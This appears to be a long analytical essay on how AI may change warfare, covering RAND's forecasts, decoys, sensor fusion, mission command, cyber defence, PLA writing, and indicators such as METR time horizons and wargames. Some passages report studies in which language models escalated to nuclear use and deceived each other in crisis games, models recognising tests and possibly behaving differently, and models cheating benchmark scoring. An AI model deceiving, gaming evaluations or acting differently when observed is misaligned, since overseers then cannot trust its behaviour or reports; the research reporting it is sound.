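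Bayes' rule shows how sensor data limits a system's ability to tell real targets from decoys, however much computing it has. Suppose a country has 10 real missile launchers and 90 decoys, and every sensor receives the same signal from both. Each contact then has a 10 percent chance of being real, however intelligent the system that studies it. If one sensor can instead detect a heat pattern that real launchers produce nine times as often as decoys do, a contact with that pattern has a 50 percent chance of being real. If a second, independent sensor finds another sign with the same nine-to-one ratio, the chance rises to 90 percent.

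Decoys work only if they fool nearly every kind of sensor the enemy has. An inflatable tank may deceive a camera but not a radar that measures movement over several days. Hiding will probably stay practical for things that are cheap to imitate, such as trucks and radio transmitters, and become harder for things that are expensive to imitate, such as airfields and large ships.

Scharre, in *Hyperwar*, expects AI to make it harder and harder for forces to hide, because it can take in so much information at once. He agrees that this will make decoys and deception more valuable, so he and RAND differ mostly on how well they will work. He also describes how slowly armies can adapt. By 1916, defenders could fire an average of 200 shots at each soldier who crossed open ground, compared with two in Napoleon's time, but tactics did not fully adapt until early 1918. Even if deception could in principle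 balance the contest, the side that is searching might therefore keep an advantage for years while the other side learns to hide.

Two papers make the more general point about missing information. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns in open-ended situations because reliable information is scarce, whereas extra computing greatly improves performance at chess or proving theorems. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that general intelligence lies mainly in how a decision-maker specifies the "state space", the list of situations that might be true. A brilliant system might include the possibility that an armoured division is fake when a tired staff officer would not, but it would still need data to work out whether the division was real.

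This argument has limits, because a more intelligent finder is also better at collecting information. It can send a drone to look from another angle, or provoke an opponent into switching on a radar. In many situations, information is scarce partly because the finder lacks good ideas about where to look.

### What the mathematics of sensor fusion implies

RAND's researchers also say that information fusion, which combines data from many sensors into one picture, is NP-hard. ScienceBlog concludes from this that no amount of processing power guarantees an answer in time.

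A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed answer. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast general method for solving it would also solve every NP problem quickly. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question. Most computer scientists believe it doesn't, but nobody has proved this.

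When two sensors each detect 20 vehicles, a computer has to decide which reports belong to the same vehicle. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair the reports, yet a standard algorithm finds the best one in a moment. With three sensors, the general problem becomes NP-hard. A large number of possibilities therefore does not by itself make a problem hard, though people often assume it does.

This argument has the same weakness as the similar one about finding nuclear weapons, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case and many real sets of reports may be easy. *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the broader claim that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, since its results mainly concern fully general methods as problems grow without bound. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that a small advantage in intelligence can bring disproportionate gains, so an AI system need not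 solve a problem perfectly to beat its rivals.

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) takes the opposite side. It concedes that AI often handles hard problems with heuristics, or shortcuts that usually work, but argues that heuristics have limits too and that some problems resist even approximate solutions. Whether sensor fusion in a real war is one of those problems is an empirical question that NP-hardness alone cannot settle.

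RAND's case is stronger because an enemy in war can deliberately create confusing situations, a problem that most uses of AI, such as planning delivery routes, don't face. Geist and Blumenthal expect fog of war machines to exploit the approximations that fusion software has to make. But the enemy must know roughly how that software works, and the hardest cases may be difficult to create. The side doing the searching can also settle for an imperfect answer. Locating 60 percent of an enemy's tanks could win a battle, although locating 60 percent of its nuclear missiles would leave it able to retaliate.

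In October 2026 AI changed the mathematics behind such arguments. OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, and Anthropic posted its own refutation. The hypothesis held that, in the worst case, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is a standard NP-hard problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a set of logical conditions. The running time of the new algorithms grows more slowly than any exponential.

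This does not make sensor fusion easy. NP-hardness never depended on the hypothesis, and P versus NP was still open in early December. An algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially can also still take a very long time. For example, one that needed 2^√n steps for n variables would need about 10³⁰ steps for 10,000 variables. The gain also does not automatically carry over to other problems. If translating a fusion problem with n reports into 3-SAT took n² variables, the new guarantee could be worse than trial and error on the original problem.

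The refutation does weaken a stronger version of RAND's claim, that the work needed to see through deception must grow exponentially with the number of decoys. Many researchers had relied on the hypothesis for results of that kind. Basing a country's security on a conjecture about what computers cannot do is also risky, because AI overturned this one in a year when almost nobody expected it. The argument from missing information is safer, since no algorithm can distinguish two objects that produce identical data.

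### Why local commanders may keep their freedom

RAND thinks armies will keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the aims and local units choose how to achieve them. It doesn't expect one brilliant AI general to direct everything, or swarms of machines to each decide for themselves.

The reasoning again starts from who has which information. A platoon can see that a bridge is down before headquarters knows, while headquarters knows where the reserves are and what the neighbouring brigade plans to do. AI can help both think, but each still knows things the other does not.

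This conclusion depends on poor communications. If every sensor could instantly send everything to headquarters, a central AI system would have all the information the platoon had, and there would be much less reason to delegate. In a war between capable opponents, jamming and the need to stay silent make such links unlikely. Delegation could also become easier if headquarters and the platoon used copies of the same model, because each could predict fairly well what the other would do after losing contact. But an enemy who found a flaw in that model could exploit it everywhere at once.

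AI may change headquarters more than it changes this division of labour. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system produced plans in less than a minute. Judges rated 97 percent of them viable, meaning they respected limits such as fuel and available aircraft. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. However, the vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand, and the trial lasted only two weeks. An operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. The test also did not measure whether the plans would beat an enemy.

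CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* draws a bolder conclusion from this kind of progress. It calls the present American staff system, which descends from Napoleon's, too slow for modern war and recommends smaller staffs built around AI agents. War on the Rocks also favours smaller staffs, because they can disperse and emit fewer signals, but warns that cutting too many experts would leave a headquarters fragile. It would cut staff who produce information but keep most of those who coordinate it and are accountable for the result. Pfaff's *From Reliability to Fit* (2026) argues that armies should pay less attention to a model's reliability by itself and more to how well it fits the people who use it. All three are compatible with RAND's forecast, since a smaller headquarters can delegate as much as a large one.

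### How better code could help cyber defence

RAND's view of cyber operations starts from the fact that an attacker needs only one flaw, while the defender has to protect everything. Suppose a network's software contains 100 flaws and an attacker has a 5 percent chance of finding each one in time. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. If AI helped programmers remove 90 of the flaws before release, the chance would fall to 40 percent, and if only one flaw remained, to 5 percent.

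In this example, removing the first half of the flaws barely helps, because the attacker still has a 92 percent chance with 50 left. Most of the benefit comes from removing the last few dozen. Defenders may therefore do a great deal of work but benefit little until few flaws remain, which may explain why RAND expects them to gain in the long term even though AI agents are currently so good at breaking into test networks.

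Armed forces will reach that point later than software companies, since they run old code that nobody has rewritten for decades. Software that guards a network can also be attacked, and ScienceBlog notes that an intruder who took over an AI security monitor would have access to the whole network. RAND forecasts that military networks will survive attacks better, but RAND's summary says attackers will always be able to get into some networks.

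### Speed, genius and human control

RAND's most direct critics think it underrates speed. An August 2026 article in Small Wars Journal claimed that forces that keep humans in control will lose. Scharre's forecast is narrower, in that he expects militaries to automate decisions when shooting a split second earlier greatly improves the chance of survival. He also discusses a possible "singularity" in warfare, a point at which humans can no longer keep up.

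The benefit of faster decisions depends on how long everything else takes. If planning an air strike takes 19 minutes and fuelling, arming and flying take another three hours, cutting the planning to one minute shortens the whole operation by only 9 percent. If a missile is 20 seconds from a ship, human approval could use up all the time available, which is why navies have for decades had defensive systems that can fire automatically. The claim in Small Wars Journal is probably right about decisions as urgent as the missile defence. It would hold for whole wars only if most important decisions were that urgent and machines made them well enough without people.

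The word "control" also covers very different arrangements. Having a commander approve every shot would seriously handicap a force in a battle between swarms, but having one choose the area, the kinds of target and when to stop might barely slow it. People who forecast that humans must give up control are often thinking of the first arrangement, while their critics defend the second.

Weisiger is sceptical about how far genius and speed could take a force commanded by AGI. His view has some historical support. Hannibal destroyed a much larger Roman army at Cannae in 216 BC and still lost the war, because Rome could raise more armies. One possible reason is that, under Lanchester's square law of combat, a commander whose plans made every unit twice as effective would lose to an enemy with 42 percent more units.

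The same equations also provide the best argument for the value of a brilliant commander. In RAND's example, 300 fighters lose to 950 aircraft that arrive together but beat them if they arrive in two groups, and a brilliant commander finds ways to split the enemy like this. Lanchester's laws take as given when and where the two forces meet, so they leave out most of what a general does. An AI commander with better judgement about these choices could be worth far more than a factor of two. Much of this advantage should cancel out against an equally capable AI commander, which is another reason to expect that RAND's conclusions depend on its assumption of similar opponents.

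### What Chinese military authors expect

Chinese military authors write a great deal about the same technologies. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, describes its modernisation in three stages. "Mechanization" means acquiring modern weapons, "informatization" means connecting those weapons and collecting their data, and "intelligentization" means using AI to manage the data and automate the weapons. Xi Jinping wants a world-class military by the middle of the century.

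*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-affiliated journals between January 2024 and July 2025. Their writers focus on kill chains, the sequences of steps from finding a target to destroying it, and want AI to link information from land, sea, air and space, coordinate many unmanned systems and move data faster. One major general described intelligent systems that enable "instant kills". A professor at the PLA's main technical university hopes AI will create a "generational gap" between China and the armed forces of developed countries.

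These goals fit poorly with RAND's second contest. A faster kill chain is most valuable if the side using it can find real targets, and RAND expects deception to keep that difficult. But the Chinese writers know about some of the problems. They worry about scarce data and inadequate algorithms, which is unsurprising because China's military last fought a major war in 1979. They also mention officers who understand little about AI, backdoors, and "information cocoons" in which commanders see only what their software selects.

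Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors rarely discuss several dangers that Western authors raise routinely, including AI systems acting outside human control and wars escalating. They describe these as possible blind spots, but PLA authors may avoid some subjects in public, or China may discuss them in secret. Wang and colleagues also caution that journal articles may not reflect what the PLA does in practice. Someone who read only American journals could likewise be too optimistic or too pessimistic about the Pentagon's adoption of AI.

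Most of what these articles describe requires image recognition, good networks and software that coordinates drones, not AGI. Much of this technology exists in some form. Wang and colleagues expect the PLA to look for more advanced uses as AI improves, and suggest that it might use AI to make up for weaknesses it sees in its own commanders. That would differ significantly from RAND's forecast, because mission command relies on trusting local officers, and a force that doubts their judgement has a reason to let a central system decide for them.

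### Which premises divide the forecasts

Some forecasters do not expect change to be gradual. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI beyond human ability within about ten years and predicts an "immediate and total disruption" of strategic thought and war. He proposes a new philosophy of war, "techno-eschatology", named after the branch of theology concerned with the end of the world. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* uses the term "eschatology" to mock such expectations, and points out that definitions of AGI are "all over the map". Its criticism of the definitions is fair, but it does not show that Zweibelson's date is wrong. His prediction that the disruption will be "immediate" is weaker than the date, because it leaves no time for adoption.

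RAND researchers writing in December took a position between these two. *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) predicts that private firms and academics will make most AI-driven discoveries and that these will spread quickly to America's rivals. A government would then have a short window in which to gain an advantage by turning a discovery into a working capability before others do.

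| Forecast | Main claim | Premise that others dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Burdette and colleagues | AI favours numbers, deception, mission command and, eventually, cyber defence | Both sides have similar AI, and information stays scarce |
| Small Wars Journal | Forces that keep humans in control will lose | Human decisions are the main source of delay |
| Weisiger | Genius and speed have limits | An AI commander would not be far better than the best human ones |
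| PLA authors | AI will make kill chains much faster and more effective | Sensors and data will be good enough to find real targets |
| Zweibelson | AGI will disrupt war immediately and totally | Armed forces can use AGI as soon as it exists |
| Foreign Affairs | Whoever converts discoveries fastest gains an advantage | Discoveries spread quickly and cannot stay secret for long |

Much of this disagreement is about which resource will be scarce once AI makes thinking abundant. Automation and speed should win if decision-making is the main limit, but speed can even make matters worse if the limit is information. For example, an enemy that strikes every contact it finds in the country with 10 launchers and 90 decoys would get through all 100 sooner with a faster kill chain, but would still use 90 percent of its missiles on decoys. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of a missile.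 An attacker with thousands of cheap weapons can afford to hit every decoy, so success in quantity, RAND's first contest, could undo much of the advantage that RAND expects for hiding.

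## Which indicators would change a forecast

Forecasters disagree about whether decisions, information or weapons will be scarce once AI makes thinking abundant, and no war has settled the question. Evidence available sooner could narrow the disagreement, but forecasters need to decide in advance what would count. If they decide after seeing the evidence, almost any news about AI can look like support for what they already believed.

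### How much one signal should move a forecast

A useful indicator is a change that outsiders can observe early enough to act on, and that is more likely under one forecast than under a rival.

Suppose an analyst gives a 20 percent chance to the forecast that AI will bring rapid, decisive military change. She decides to watch, until 2030, for units with AI agents repeatedly beating similar units without them in free-play exercises. She thinks she would see this with probability 0.6 if the forecast is true and 0.2 if it is false. If she does see it, Bayes' rule gives:

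P(forecast given signal) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 0.43

The signal doubles her estimate, but she should still think the forecast is more likely false than true. If 2030 comes without the signal, she should lower her estimate to 0.08/0.72, or about 11 percent. This second update is easy to forget because no event prompts it.

A second, independent signal of the same strength would raise her estimate from 43 to 69 percent. But if the second signal usually appears whenever the first does, it might be only 1.2 times as likely when the forecast is true as when it is false, and her estimate would rise only to 47 percent. AI benchmarks often have this problem. Pruet and colleagues note that models' gains in mathematics, coding and writing tend to arrive together, so good results on five benchmarks are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

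### General capability

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent can run. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times. It then gives each model six runs at every task and fits a curve, which one can write as:

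P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on 80 percent of four-hour tasks but reaches 99 percent only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR does not report 99 percent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately.

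*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure and put the best models of the time at around 110 minutes. In METR's data from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

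The human times used for comparison are also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged the task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. Difficulty for AI also does not rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

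In November METR published a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. For instance, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

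The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. If the best score had risen by exactly 14 points a year from the 136.6 scored by o1-mini, an early reasoning model, it would have reached about 167 by then, so progress has recently been faster than the trend.

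Neither measure shows what a model would do for a general's staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that top the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Why real work gives lower figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often AI agents inside the company complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

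Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that the famous charts mislead. He calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR's human testers are new to each task and can take up to ten times as long as someone who knows the project, but even a tenfold difference would not explain all of it.

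Naam's charts and OpenAI's rising success rates can both be right. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two bands of task length suggests that the 50 percent horizon grew from about 50 minutes in March to more than two hours in October, while the 80 percent horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two bands are very little data for fitting a curve, but the result is close to Naam's. It would mean that agents became much better at sometimes finishing long tasks but only slightly better at reliably finishing short ones.

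The 50 percent horizon is a fair guide to how soon a planning staff will benefit from AI, because the staff can generate twenty drafts and throw away the bad ones. Since a missile battery needs the right answer the first time, forecasts about autonomous weapons should depend more on reliability, which seems to be improving more slowly.

The gap between leaders and followers is better evidence about claims of a decisive lead than anyone's absolute score. If AI speeds up AI research enough for the leader to pull away, the gap should widen. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in October the best open-weight model matched the cybersecurity scores that the top closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. In 2028, an 18-month gap would be good evidence for a runaway lead, and a three-month gap would be good evidence against it.

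### AI pilots

METR's tasks also mostly lack several features of war. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. No task involves competing or cooperating with other agents, few require a model to ration a scarce resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Tests of military tasks should therefore be better evidence of how AI would perform in war, though there are far fewer of them.

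Air combat has the longest series of tests. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a simulated dogfighting contest between AI pilots from eight teams. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0. If the two had been equally good, the program would have won 5–0 only about 3 percent of the time. But the program received its opponent's exact position, while the human had to look for the opposing plane through a virtual-reality headset. The program also won with head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid in training.

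DARPA and the Air Force next put AI pilots into the X-62A, a modified F-16. Over 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The X-62A then flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, but the Air Force did not say which aircraft won. The two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A's cockpit but did not have to take over during the dogfights.

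Later tests were closer to how modern fighters would fight. In May and June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the AI company Helsing had software fly a Gripen E in three tests of combat beyond visual range. The software manoeuvred the aircraft and cued the pilot to fire, and its last opponent was a real Gripen D. Late that year two uncrewed jets, Turkey's Kizilelma and the Australian-built MQ-28, each used an air-to-air missile to destroy a target drone that did not fight back.

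These tests leave little doubt that software can fly a fighter in combat manoeuvres, so a forecast that this capability exists should be close to certain. They should barely change a forecast about who would win an air war, which also depends on tankers, runways, missiles and jamming. Better evidence for that forecast would be a published win rate from exercises with many aircraft on each side, against pilots who had months to look for patterns in how the software flies.

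### Wargames and simulated crises

Wargames at least include an opponent. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to simulate a fight between American and Russian companies. Participants played once with ordinary forces and once with robotic vehicles and AI-assisted awareness of the battlefield. The Russian side easily exploited the weaknesses of remotely operated vehicles, which jamming can cut off from their operators. Two games cannot show which side would win, but the players often used the robots as bait, which a list of the vehicles' specifications would not have suggested.

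In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested how five language models behave when they lead a country in three scenarios. In each simulation, one model played all eight imaginary nations. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from sending a message to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes with little warning. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without safety training.

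That study had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to teams drawn from 214 national security experts and to language models playing such teams. The experts and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices varied considerably with the scenario.

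The models in both studies are now obsolete. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model gave in. These newer models also deceived one another and reasoned about what their opponents believed.

The 95 percent figure is not the chance that an AI adviser would recommend nuclear war. The game offered nuclear strikes as an option, its casualties weren't real, and GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when a game had a deadline. If one rule change can alter a model's behaviour that much, a single escalation rate is a poor indicator. A more useful measure would be how often human staffs in exercises accept a model's advice to escalate, since governments are likely to use models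 as advisers long before they let them command.

Operational planning is further along, but the test at Nellis Air Force Base had no opponent. *From Data to Victory* (Goldman and Grossman, 2026) suggests that progress will be slower here than in coding, because code is plentiful and easy to check, whereas high-quality data about warfighting is scarce. Ukraine and Russia have collected more of this data than anyone else, so models trained on it could improve faster than American tests suggest.

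### Chips, electricity and OpenAI's two measures

Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million graphics chips dedicated to AI. At roughly 1 to 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would need 5 to 7.5 gigawatts, or about the output of five to seven large nuclear reactors. Outsiders can see power stations and data centres of this size, so electricity is a good check on claims about chips, but they can't tell from seeing these facilities what the chips are doing.

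Running models may become as important a use of chips as training them. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, at list prices, and the heaviest tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. If 10,000 staff officers used agents as much as the median researcher, they would use $24 million worth a day, or almost $9 billion a year.

Pruet and colleagues propose two measures of a country's computing capacity. National Inference Compute is the sustained rate at which a country can produce model output of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time from a political decision to use computing for a national purpose until that capacity is ready. Latency matters because most chips belong to companies with other customers.

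An invented example shows how the two interact. Country A can run ten times as many AI agents as country B, but needs 60 days to turn its commercial data centres over to military work, while B needs two. After 30 days of a crisis, B has had 28 days of work from its agents and A has had none. A catches up in total output on about day 66. B would therefore have the advantage throughout a shorter war, though its head start would hardly matter in a long one.

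Both measures would be worth having, though OpenAI sells model output and benefits if governments treat it as a strategic resource. Output of "a given quality" is difficult to measure because a good model may solve a problem with a tenth of the output that a poor one needs, so counting output would make the poor model look more productive. Counting completed tasks would be better. Latency is even harder to measure, because a country can do so accurately only by holding a drill, which a rival might mistake for preparation to attack.

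Drone production is the most mature resource indicator because it has already mattered in a war. Growing orders are evidence that cheap weapons will remain numerous, but they are weak evidence about AGI while people still fly most of the drones.

### Why planning depth could produce sudden jumps

Indicators work best when change is gradual. Pruet and colleagues argue that some military benefits of AI might appear abruptly. Their example is planning depth, the number of successive decisions whose consequences a system can reliably foresee.

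Many operations contain traps, which are moves that look good at first and turn out badly only later. Suppose a commander moves his fuel forward, which speeds up his advance through eleven decisions, but at the twelfth he finds that all his supplies depend on one bridge. A planner who can see eleven decisions ahead recommends the move, while one who can see twelve rejects it and can set the same trap for an enemy. Tests against this trap therefore show no improvement as a system's planning depth grows from six decisions to eleven, and the system first passes at twelve.

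More computing increases planning depth slowly if a planner has to search every option. With five choices at each step, ten times as much computing adds fewer than one and a half steps. Better judgement adds much more depth, because a planner that can rule out three of the five choices at each step can search 23 steps ahead with less computing than a full search of ten steps. So a better model could sharply increase planning depth even if a country's stock of chips had barely changed.

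The argument is sound for a single trap, but a war contains many traps of different depths. If they range from five to fifty steps deep, a planner that gradually sees further will gradually avoid more of them, and the sudden jump in performance will mostly disappear. Missing information also limits useful depth, because nobody can plan 23 steps ahead from wrong facts. Abrupt gains are therefore most likely in operations where one kind of trap dominates and the facts are well known, as in some logistics problems. Researchers could test this by planting traps of known depth in wargames and recording which ones human staffs and AI planners notice.

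This indicator would be valuable but possibly dangerous, because public evidence that one country's planners were just short of an important depth might tempt a rival into a preventive attack.

### Adoption and combat

Adoption indicators are the most informative about military effect, provided observers track changes in doctrine, units, promotions and budgets rather than how many people use a chat tool. The barriers Steckler describes are a reason to expect those changes to come slowly.

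Goldman (a strategist at the National Security Agency) and Grossman list where military AI projects fail. Some lack good data or the computers to process it. Others produce a working model that never leaves the laboratory, or that nobody trains soldiers to use. An observer could therefore count how many models reach soldiers trained to use them, and measure how quickly a unit can update a model after the enemy changes its methods. The National Security Agency achieved a similar gain in speed in Iraq in 2007, when a system that combined intelligence inside the country cut the time for information to reach troops from days or weeks to hours or even minutes.

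Goldman and Grossman argue that a force does not need the newest AI model. In the Second World War, British controllers used a simple geometric rule to direct fighters towards bombers, and the interception rate rose to about 90 percent when the controllers knew the bombers' altitude. If Goldman and Grossman are right, a six-month lead in models is a weak sign of a military lead.

How much authority a force delegates to AI is a separate indicator from how widely it uses AI, because a force might use AI everywhere and still require a person to approve each attack. If it began to let AI systems choose targets in offensive operations, forecasters should considerably raise their probability of war at machine speed, regardless of benchmark results.

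Combat gives the least ambiguous evidence, but that evidence comes late and the enemy reacts to it. Drone strikes in Ukraine increased during 2026, but Russian casualties did not rise in proportion, so an analyst who counted only strikes could have overestimated the growth in advantage. The best comparison is between similar units in similar places, with and without the technology. Such comparisons are rarely possible because commanders send the best equipment where they need it most.

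### Tests that models recognise and measures that become targets

A model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models conversation transcripts from tests and from real use. In pairs of one test and one real transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. This affects tests of behaviour more than tests of skill. A model that solves a hard problem has the skill whether or not it recognises the test, but one that shows restraint in a crisis game may only be doing what it thinks the examiners want.

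People also distort measures once they start to matter. Sarma and colleagues report that developers' models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years. Some tests were never very good. In October Epoch AI had enough information to grade four benchmarks and found three flawed. METR has to check its results for runs where a model cheated the scoring instead of doing the task. Armed forces have the same problem, for example with the points Ukrainian units earn for verified hits. If a government made National Inference Compute a goal, officials could meet it by building data centres that no military unit knew how to use.

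### What rivals could hide

Laboratories can already hide their best models. METR's investigators spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that its AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that they saw three internal models better than any the public has seen, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most convincing before publication. A foreign government without such invited access would probably see much less, so public scores are best read as a minimum estimate of what the best models can do.

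An absence of visible signals should lower a forecast of mass adoption much more than a forecast of a secret breakthrough, because the signals that are easiest to hide are mostly those of a sudden advantage. A rival could hide planning software as easily as it could hide that it had broken an enemy's code, since both kinds of work fit inside an ordinary data centre. It could also change a weapon's rules for opening fire overnight with a software update. It would struggle to hide a new power station, a drone industry, or the retraining of a hundred thousand soldiers, but these are signs of slower change.

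States can fake signals too. Staging a demonstration costs far less than reorganising an army, so expensive and lasting changes deserve more weight than impressive tests.

### Expert surveys and forecasting platforms

Analysts rely on people's judgment when they lack measurements. Sarma and colleagues compare the main methods of dating AGI. Prediction markets and models based on computing power give central estimates in the 2030s, while the largest survey of AI researchers gives 2047. That survey estimate was 13 years earlier than the one from the year before, and rewording a question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

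Experts and crowds disagree less than their forecasts suggest. The researchers answered in 2023, before the first reasoning models, while market forecasts can change every day. The survey also set a higher bar for AGI than many platforms do. Researchers, forecasters and modellers have all moved towards earlier dates, but their methods are only partly independent because they all see the same new models and charts. This weakens Sarma and colleagues' argument that the shared movement strengthens the signal because the methods are independent.

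Very few questions on these platforms concern military effects. One that does is *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024), on Metaculus. In November 2025, 59 forecasters put the chance at 6 percent. On a related question, forecasters put the chance of a third world war within five years of AGI at 8 percent.

The 6 percent is useful mainly as a sign that hobbyist forecasters find the idea unlikely but not absurd. The question is due to resolve at the start of 2036, so AGI would have to arrive by about the end of 2030 for the five years to pass in time. Until the question resolves, forecasters get no feedback and have little reason to update their answers. Even then, one outcome can't show whether 6 percent was a better forecast than 2 percent.

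Forecasting platforms would be more useful if they asked questions that resolve soon and bear on a decision. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, which ask how an outcome would change if a government chose differently. For example, a platform could ask whether the Autonomous Warfare Command will open on schedule if Congress grants the special purchasing powers it is considering, and whether it will if Congress does not. Nobody has a record today of which forecasters to trust on military adoption, and a few years of such questions would provide one.

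### Which forecast each indicator would move

The thresholds below are judgements, and each observation is weaker evidence if it comes from a single test or an interested party.

| Indicator | Forecast it would raise | Forecast it would lower | Could a rival hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reliably finish week-long tasks in real workplaces | AGI arrives by the early 2030s | AGI is decades away | Yes, inside a laboratory |
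| The gap between leading and following models grows beyond a year | One state gains a decisive lead | Rivals catch up quickly | Partly |
| AI pilots beat skilled human squadrons that can jam and deceive them | Uncrewed aircraft take over much air combat | Crewed fighters keep their main role | Partly, since large exercises are visible |
| AI planners avoid and set traps that human staffs miss | Sudden gains in military planning | AI improves planning only gradually | Yes |
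| Staffs in exercises often accept AI advice to escalate | AI makes crises more dangerous | Human judgement keeps AI advice in check | Yes |
| National Inference Compute predicts which forces do better | The richest states keep their lead | Small, flexible forces catch up | Partly, since power use is visible |
| A country shortens its Compute Mobilization Latency to days | AI gives an advantage in short crises | Only long wars reward large computing resources | Yes, until it holds a drill |
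| Factories produce cheap autonomous drones by the million | Quantity beats quality | A few advanced aircraft dominate | No, at that scale |
| Doctrine, units and promotions change around AI | Adoption takes years | Adoption takes decades | No, in a large force |
| Forces let AI choose targets in offensive operations | Wars speed up beyond human control | People keep approving most attacks | Yes, it can be a software setting |
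| Units with AI repeatedly defeat similar units without it in war | AI decides battles | AI changes tactics but not results | Partly, and both sides may exaggerate |
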